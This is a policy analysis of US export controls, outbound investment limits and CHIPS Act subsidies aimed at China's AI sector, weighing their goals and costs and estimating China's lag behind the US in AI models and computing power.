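# Is US policy toward China's AI sector well calibrated? Export controls, investment limits and domestic investment compared

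## The three sets of measures and how each is meant to work

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 the US government has used three sets of measures to stay ahead. It restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires investors to report others. It also subsidises chip research and factories at home.

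Officials defend the restrictions mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, cites the use of advanced AI for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Washington is divided over the mix of measures. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes one camp that would lift the chip controls, partly so that Chinese companies keep relying on American suppliers, and another that thinks sales to China fill gaps in its ability to make chips.

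### Chips and compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that specialise in multiplying very large tables of numbers. An AI model consists mostly of such tables. They contain billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output.

To train a model, a developer feeds it a huge quantity of text or other data and adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic. Running a model, called inference, does not change the parameters. One answer occupies a few chips for seconds, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many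 chips. The speed of inference is usually limited by how fast memory can deliver the parameters to the processor. Training now involves more inference than it used to, because developers do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed.

The weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, made for Chinese customers illustrate the difference. After BIS restricted its A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips that mostly hampered training. BIS restricted those a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory. The Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for inference.

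US law measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. If the same chip performs 2,000 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000. Without the multiplication, the chip would look twice as powerful when its maker quoted the 8-bit speed. TPP leaves out memory and links to other chips, so a rule that uses TPP alone can miss a chip like the H20.

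Making an AI chip takes several industries, and American and allied companies lead in all of them.

| Link in the chain | What it contributes | American and allied leaders | Prominent Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The chip's circuit plan, drawn up with specialised software | Nvidia and AMD (US); Synopsys and Cadence (US) for the software | Huawei |
| Chip factory | The processor itself, printed on silicon | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC |
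| Memory maker | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | ChangXin Memory Technologies |
| Toolmaker | The machines inside the factories | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |

ASML's position is the most extreme because no other company sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the factories there depend on American tools, and their customers depend on American design software. This dependence lets Washington restrict chips made abroad.

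### What each measure is meant to do

Export controls are meant to deny China inputs to AI development, such as advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States should hold "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, officials designed the controls that followed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time. Each generation of leading models has needed more compute than the last. The reasoning is that if China can buy chips only up to a fixed performance level while everyone else's improve, its handicap will grow each year without any new rule.

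Denying China finished chips would achieve little in the long run if Chinese factories could make equivalents, so the controls also cover chipmaking tools and, since 2024, high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* puts limiting China's access to advanced AI chips first among the strategic aims, and the restrictions on tools support that aim by slowing China's development of substitutes. This approach rests on three assumptions, each open to dispute: that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back, that few chips leak through, and that Chinese industry takes a long time to catch up.

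Investment limits deny Chinese companies American money and the expertise that comes with it. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, gave the rationale in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026): "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can." This argument is stronger when applied to what experienced American investors bring besides cash, such as management advice, introductions to engineers and customers, and a reputation that attracts other investors. It is not very convincing for cash alone, because the Chinese state already spends heavily on chips and AI. Investment limits also complement the export controls. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, replacing them becomes more profitable, and without investment limits American funds could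 help finance the replacements.

Domestic support raises America's own capacity to make chips and doesn't act on China directly. GAO, Congress's audit office, traces the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provides more than $50 billion over six years, to the chip shortages of the pandemic and to worries about how few advanced chips the country could make. AFP's *The US-China Chip War in Dates* (2025) also cites the fear that China might come to dominate the industry through state-backed investment. Building and running a chip factory costs more in the United States than in East Asia, and the subsidy covers part of the difference. The security case is mostly about Taiwan, because a blockade or a war there would cut off American buyers too. A factory takes years to build, so the subsidy takes effect much later than a ban on shipments, which can have an effect within weeks.

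The measures can also work against one another. The Congressional Research Service notes that looser rules before 2018 let American chip companies earn revenue in China but also helped China build competing capabilities. Stopping those sales ends that help, but it also cuts the companies' revenue, which funds much of their research.

### Who decides, and how a licence works

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, so it can change a chip limit overnight. The Treasury runs the programme of investment limits, which began in 2023 with an executive order under emergency powers. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the COINS Act. Congress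 also approves the money for domestic factories and research.

In practice the White House often decides first. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule followed in January. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests that the formal division of labour is a poor guide to who writes the rules.

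A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. BIS and other agencies review each company's application, and the outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant makes a strong enough case for approval. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve applications under a presumption of denial, and case-by-case review does not guarantee approval.

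Still, companies behave very differently under presumed denial and case-by-case review. Under presumed denial, a licence was unlikely to be granted, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved chips up to the level of the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

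Some licence requirements depend on the product and its destination, while others depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, including Huawei and SMIC. A supplier needs a licence to sell them controlled goods, often including goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. Companies can get around the list by reorganising. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

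In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to extend the list automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November during a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The foreign direct product rule lets the US control some items made abroad, such as chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers. An item made with American technology, software or equipment can fall under US export law if it also meets the rule's other conditions, which may concern its performance or its customer. Hardly any advanced factory works without American tools, so the rule's reach is very wide. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020, extended it to advanced computing chips in 2022, and in 2024 extended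 it to more chips and chipmaking tools, which brought in South Korean companies operating in China. Foreign companies have a strong reason to comply because BIS can cut them off from American suppliers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the sequence of measures

The most ambitious attempt to control chips worldwide never took effect in practice. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which aimed to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips or compute through third countries. It sorted the world into tiers:

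- The United States and 18 partner countries could obtain chips without a licence.
- Most other countries needed one. Approved data centres there could expect a yes, but the rule capped the total computing power that each company could place in each country.
- China, Russia, North Korea and others faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also controlled, for the first time, the unpublished parameters of the most advanced AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

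Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's law firm note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the text, including the control on model parameters. It kept an important part, under which the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips applies to shipments to any country. Before 2025, its reach was narrower.

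In order, drawing on the Congressional Research Service table of chip rules, Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and the later official notices, the main steps are:

- August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS Act.
- October 2022: BIS requires licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and restricts Americans from helping Chinese factories to make advanced chips.
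- August 2023: Biden orders limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI.
- October 2023: BIS redraws its thresholds to catch the chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below them.
- November 2024: the Treasury publishes the detailed investment rule.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and puts 140 more names on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May says it will not enforce it.
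- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20, for which it had begun to require a licence that spring, in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, and Congress passes the COINS Act.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review.
- October 2026: the Treasury proposes a rule to carry out the COINS Act.
- November 2026: BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

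The last two documents in that list use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones use AI. Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026) and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The new term is easy to misread because AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Some agencies still write AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). In export law only the wording has changed, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" of November 2026 are AI chips.

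## Choosing a standard for judging the policy

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). About a week later Kevin Hassett, another senior official, said controls would tighten if advanced chips had reached China (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Whether the restrictions are well calibrated depends on their goal, and officials have given at least three since 2022.

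### The stated goals

The narrowest goal is to keep advanced AI away from China's military and intelligence services. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, called this his "north star" in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the October 2022 controls. The investment limits have a similar purpose. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Congress said in the COINS Act that American money should not help an adversary's military modernisation, surveillance or human rights abuses.

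Jake Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, set three weeks before the October 2022 controls, is much broader. The United States previously used a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped that approach for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. On a sliding scale, Washington can let China buy an older chip whenever a better one comes out, which Sullivan's goal doesn't allow. His goal also sets no limit on the size of the lead, so it can't by itself be used to show that a restriction is too strict. Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones, argues for a version of this goal in which the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

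The third goal is to keep the world, China included, on American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its license review for H200 sales to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). According to Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on American technology and stop it from developing alternatives. Trump also gave commercial reasons, namely jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers (JD Supra, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

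The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mixed these goals in the January rule. It cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" while making it easier to sell China a better chip than China could make. It also capped shipments of each product to China at half the shipments to American users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that developments that month "sent mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. The subsidies have another aim, a safer supply of chips.

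### The same sale as a success and a failure

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the January rule could allow Chinese companies to buy about 890,000 H200 chips. Buying them all would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. Chinese developers could then train larger models and serve many more users, so the policy would fail if its goal is the largest possible US lead. It would succeed if the goal is Chinese dependence on American technology, because Chinese engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei would lose customers.

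If China refuses to buy, both verdicts are reversed. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) noted that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue. Someone who wants the largest US lead should be fairly pleased with such low sales, at least in the short run.

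The military goal is harder to apply. IAPS argues that American exporters can't verify what Chinese buyers do with chips after delivery, and points to dozens of tenders in which the Chinese military sought tools built on DeepSeek's commercial models. If IAPS is right, keeping advanced AI from the military means holding back the whole Chinese AI sector, which in practice is the same as the goal of keeping a US lead in AI. Even that might not keep AI from the military, since some military uses probably need little compute.

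Much of the disagreement between supporters of the lead goal and supporters of the dependence goal is about timing. Dependence helps American security mainly if it leaves Chinese chips worse than they would otherwise be, so the case for it rests on a prediction about the lead in later years. Supporters of sales accept a smaller lead now in the hope of a larger one later. The most useful common standard is therefore the size of the lead over time, weighed against its cost. This standard leaves out some things, such as the leverage Washington gets from being able to cut off a dependent customer. It also assumes that the United States gains by racing, which some critics deny.

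### Calibration at the margin

A measure is too loose if tightening it by one step would do more good than harm, and too strict if loosening it by one step would. It is well calibrated if neither change is worth making.

IAPS estimates that lowering the cap on H200 sales from 50% to 25% of American shipments would withhold about 445,000 chips. The cap is too loose if the extra lead from withholding those chips is worth more than the sales. Whether chip controls work at all is a separate question, because a set of controls can be well worth having even if the last step was a mistake, or can disappoint because it stopped one step short and left a gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, likewise argued that what matters in the H200 decision is whether China gets a few hundred thousand such chips or several million.

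The steps could be based on the ratio of American to Chinese compute instead of chip models or percentages. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes judging sales by this ratio, which would let the permitted volume rise as American capacity grows.

Congress wrote a similar standard into the Export Control Reform Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), the government should use export controls only after fully considering the economic impact and "only to the extent necessary". It should also keep evaluating their effect on American competitiveness. This standard is hard to reconcile with a goal of the largest possible lead, because it makes economic cost part of the decision.

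### Four tests

Congress told officials who set controls on emerging technologies to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how the controls affect its development at home and how well they limit its spread (the text is on govinfo, the government's publications site). These factors are close to the first three tests below. The fourth matters because export controls, investment limits and domestic investment work at very different speeds.

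- Effect on China's capability: how much worse, later or more expensive does the measure make Chinese AI? A measure that annoys Chinese companies without slowing them fails this test.
- Cost to the United States: what do American companies, taxpayers and allies give up? This includes future sales, if customers who switch to Chinese suppliers never come back.
- Ease of evasion: how cheaply can Chinese companies get the same thing by another route, such as smuggling, renting or buying from a third country?
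- Time to take effect or be undone: how soon does the measure bite, and can Washington reverse a mistake? BIS can restore a ban overnight but can't recall chips already delivered. Nor will a Chinese chip industry that grew up under a ban disappear when the ban ends.

Delay can also come from inside the government. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action in May, August and early November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but that the Commerce Department had still not acted by 11 November.

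### What the evidence can show

The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, called the counterfactual.

Analysts praise export controls one moment and condemn them the next, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes to a lack of well-defined measures of success. The debate over the Chinese company DeepSeek is an example. The release of its R1 model in January 2025 led to a reassessment of assumptions about the global competition, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A Brookings Institution article that month argued that controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that controls had substantially slowed China, and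 that they affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. One good model can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips.

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence, and each is good for something different.

The timing of events can show that a change followed a policy measure. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Comparing the two helps to account for worldwide trends, such as the excitement after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but not for anything else that affected only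 China at the time, such as its government's promotion of open-source software. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only an association between the policy events and the increase.

Company statements are most reliable about the company's own accounts. According to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge in May 2025 for unsold stock after BIS began to require a licence for the H20, and it expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. Huang's claim that controls encourage Chinese rivals (Fortune, 2025) may well be true, but it is a forecast by someone who was then selling the chips, so it needs other support. Even the accounts need care, because their China figure was based on where Nvidia billed customers, which can differ from where the chips went.

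Comparing firms can show whether the controls hurt American industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that a 2024 CSIS analysis found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. This is somewhat reassuring, but the AI boom brought many new orders to some of the companies that the controls hit hardest, which could hide real damage. Such a comparison also doesn't measure China's capability.

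Simulations can explore policies that nobody has tried, but their results depend on assumptions that have to be checked against other evidence. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on the number format used to compare chips. Estimates of the January rule's ceiling also vary, from IAPS's 890,000 chips to the Institute for Progress's one million and the two million in AI Frontiers' article.

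Claims about what would have happened without the policy are most reliable when they concern a specific blocked sale. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says China would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. It is much less clear how good Chinese chips would be today if the machine had arrived.

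### A break-even example

Since the value of a lead is so uncertain, it helps to turn the question round and ask how much a month of lead must be worth for a ban to pay. The H20 gives a starting point. The sum needs five assumptions:

- Sales: without the ban, Nvidia would have sold $8 billion of H20s every quarter for a year, or $32 billion in all.
- Profit: those sales would have earned 74.8%, the gross margin that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026. Gross margin suits this purpose because Nvidia would pay for its research and administration either way.
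- Replacement: Nvidia could not have sold the chips, or the factory capacity behind them, to anyone else.
- Effect: the ban keeps China three months further behind for that year than it would otherwise have been.
- Other effects: none. The sum leaves out the charge for unsold stock, Chinese retaliation and any boost to Chinese chipmakers.

The lost profit is then about $24 billion, and the ban breaks even if a month of lead, held for a year, is worth $8 billion to the United States. Using revenue instead of profit would raise that break-even value to almost $11 billion, which is too high because Nvidia doesn't have to pay to make chips it doesn't sell. By comparison, the CHIPS Act costs between $8 billion and $9 billion a year.

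The fourth assumption is the weakest, and the first and third are not much stronger. The table shows how much a month of lead must be worth when these assumptions change.

| Lost profit over the year | Ban adds 1 month of lead | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion (the assumptions above) | $24 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| $12 billion (Nvidia resells half the chips elsewhere) | $12 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
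| $63 billion (Chinese demand has grown as fast as Nvidia's revenue since early 2025) | $63 billion | $21 billion | $10.5 billion |

Six months is probably too generous. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that having five times China's compute would give the US a total lead of only three to six months, and denying China one weakened chip for a year should account for only part of that. But the cost could also be close to zero when chips are scarce, since Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers instead.

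Beijing's choices matter as well. Nvidia's latest outlook assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), even though H200 licences are available. If China would turn the chips away anyway, a ban would do little harm or good. If Huang is right that selling chips to China holds back Chinese chipmakers, a ban could shorten the US lead in the long run, and it would then be unjustified however highly we value each month of lead.

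## How far behind China is in models and computing power

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured and how. The United States has roughly five to nine times as much computing power as China, which on a simple calculation should put China one to two years behind. Export controls act on computing power and affect models only indirectly, so judging them requires explaining why the model gap is so much smaller than that calculation suggests.

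### The lag in models

The shortest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026). It compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score and counted the days since. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

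This sort of figure depends heavily on the day of the count, so an average over many releases is a better guide than any one reading. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed. It would be 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot began to sell access to the model. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks and several American releases later, Kimi trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

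Other testers place Chinese models further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through its own set of benchmarks in April. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks both hacking and general ability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index for the latter, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

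| Tester | Date | What it compared with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
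| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese models, open or closed, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the reverse when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, while in hacking it performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months later. CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's previous model.

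Hacking tests may also become less informative about China's real ability, because a low score can partly reflect a developer's caution. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working exploits before publishing its weights.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones but eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are private. American developers presumably tune to public tests too, so the difference suggests that the makers of open models do it more, or that their models cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from IKEA parts, which few developers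 can have trained for, provides similar evidence. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test.

All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the developer can use. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American developers hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Comparisons of open-weight models can also overstate the gap, because they miss any stronger closed model from China. The last row of the table includes closed Chinese models, and in that series every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

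Chinese state media tend to express the performance gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure is hard to interpret because when every leading model scores above 90% on a test, their scores can't differ by much, even if one model is far better at difficult work.

Four to eight months seems a fairer summary of China's lag in models than three, because private tests show longer lags and the three-month figure rests on one strong release. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology writer Dan Wang estimates six to nine months.

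### The shortfall in compute

Estimates put total US AI compute at about five to nine times China's. The AI Futures Project uses five, Wang uses seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine. Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, which means dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Like TPP, this measure ignores memory and can be a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model.

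The Chinese side of the ratio is the harder one to estimate. American cloud companies report their spending to shareholders, and chip designers report their sales. Smuggled chips appear in nobody's accounts, and rented ones sit in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites figures from the South China Morning Post that put the compute Chinese companies rent abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents this year. That is a lot for China but not for the United States. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chinese-made chips don't yet fill the gap either, since Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, by the estimate of Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

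Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on what companies disclose. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that its computers can draw up to 286 megawatts and that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites can't establish a national ratio, but a fourteenfold difference between flagship sites makes it hard to believe that China is secretly close to parity.

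China also trails in spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion this year, according to Brookings, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans just over $53 billion across three years. The average for the four American companies is about $160 billion a year, roughly nine times Alibaba's $18 billion. The comparison is rough, because the American total includes some ordinary cloud computing and the Chinese total leaves out what companies pay to rent chips. The gap looks smaller across all companies. AI Futures Project estimates from public reports that Chinese spending on AI chips in 2025 was about a quarter of American spending.

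The gap in computing power looks larger among companies that only develop models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### From compute to months

A short formula converts a shortfall in compute into time. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower has 1/k as much. Some number of years ago, t, the leader had only what the follower has now. Since then its compute has grown k-fold, so g^t = k. Taking logarithms to solve for t, and multiplying by 12 to get months, gives:

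months behind = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

With a tenfold shortfall and fourfold annual growth, that is 12 × 2.30 / 1.39, or about 20 months.

The right growth rate for converting a gap in compute into a time lag is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while total compute capacity, estimated from chip sales, grew 2.6-fold in the past year. Slower growth means a longer lag, because the leader took longer to get from the follower's level to its own.

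| US compute advantage (k) | Growth of 2.6× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 7 times | 24 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| 9 times | 28 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 29 months | 25 months | 20 months |

China's lag in months is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between American and Chinese compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of Chinese compute therefore cuts the lag by six months, whether China starts from a twentieth of the American total or from half.

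The formula can also convert a lag into a compute ratio. If compute grows fourfold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 1.4, and an eight-month lag to a ratio of 2.5. Chinese developers therefore perform as though they had two to six times as much compute as the national totals suggest.

### Why the model gap is smaller

Part of the discrepancy comes from the formula, which treats compute as the only thing that improves. Developers also find better methods, so the same compute produces a better model each year. A Chinese developer with as much compute as an American one had 20 months ago can use newer methods than the American one had then. If methods known to both sides triple the value of compute every year (an assumption for illustration), effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year instead of 4, and a tenfold shortfall in compute amounts to a lag of 11 months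 instead of 20. The lag shrinks only to the extent that the methods spread. American labs publish less than they used to, but a good deal still reaches China through papers, engineers who change jobs and the published weights of other models.

Chinese developers also share a lot with one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close most of the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Only one company then has to pay for the most expensive training run. Moonshot similarly reused its own base model. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more post-training. The lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro.

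A country's total number of chips is also a poor guide to how good its best model will be. American chips are divided among several rival labs and many other uses, above all serving customers. China could match the largest American training runs by gathering a fraction of its chips in one place, and CSIS judged that it had enough to match a run on about 100,000 chips. But CSIS also expects a frontier run to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and a small national total would then be a hard limit. In the meantime, Chinese developers can use scarce chips for training and accept slower or smaller services. Publishing the weights makes this easier, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Developers can also ease the shortage by renting computing power abroad.

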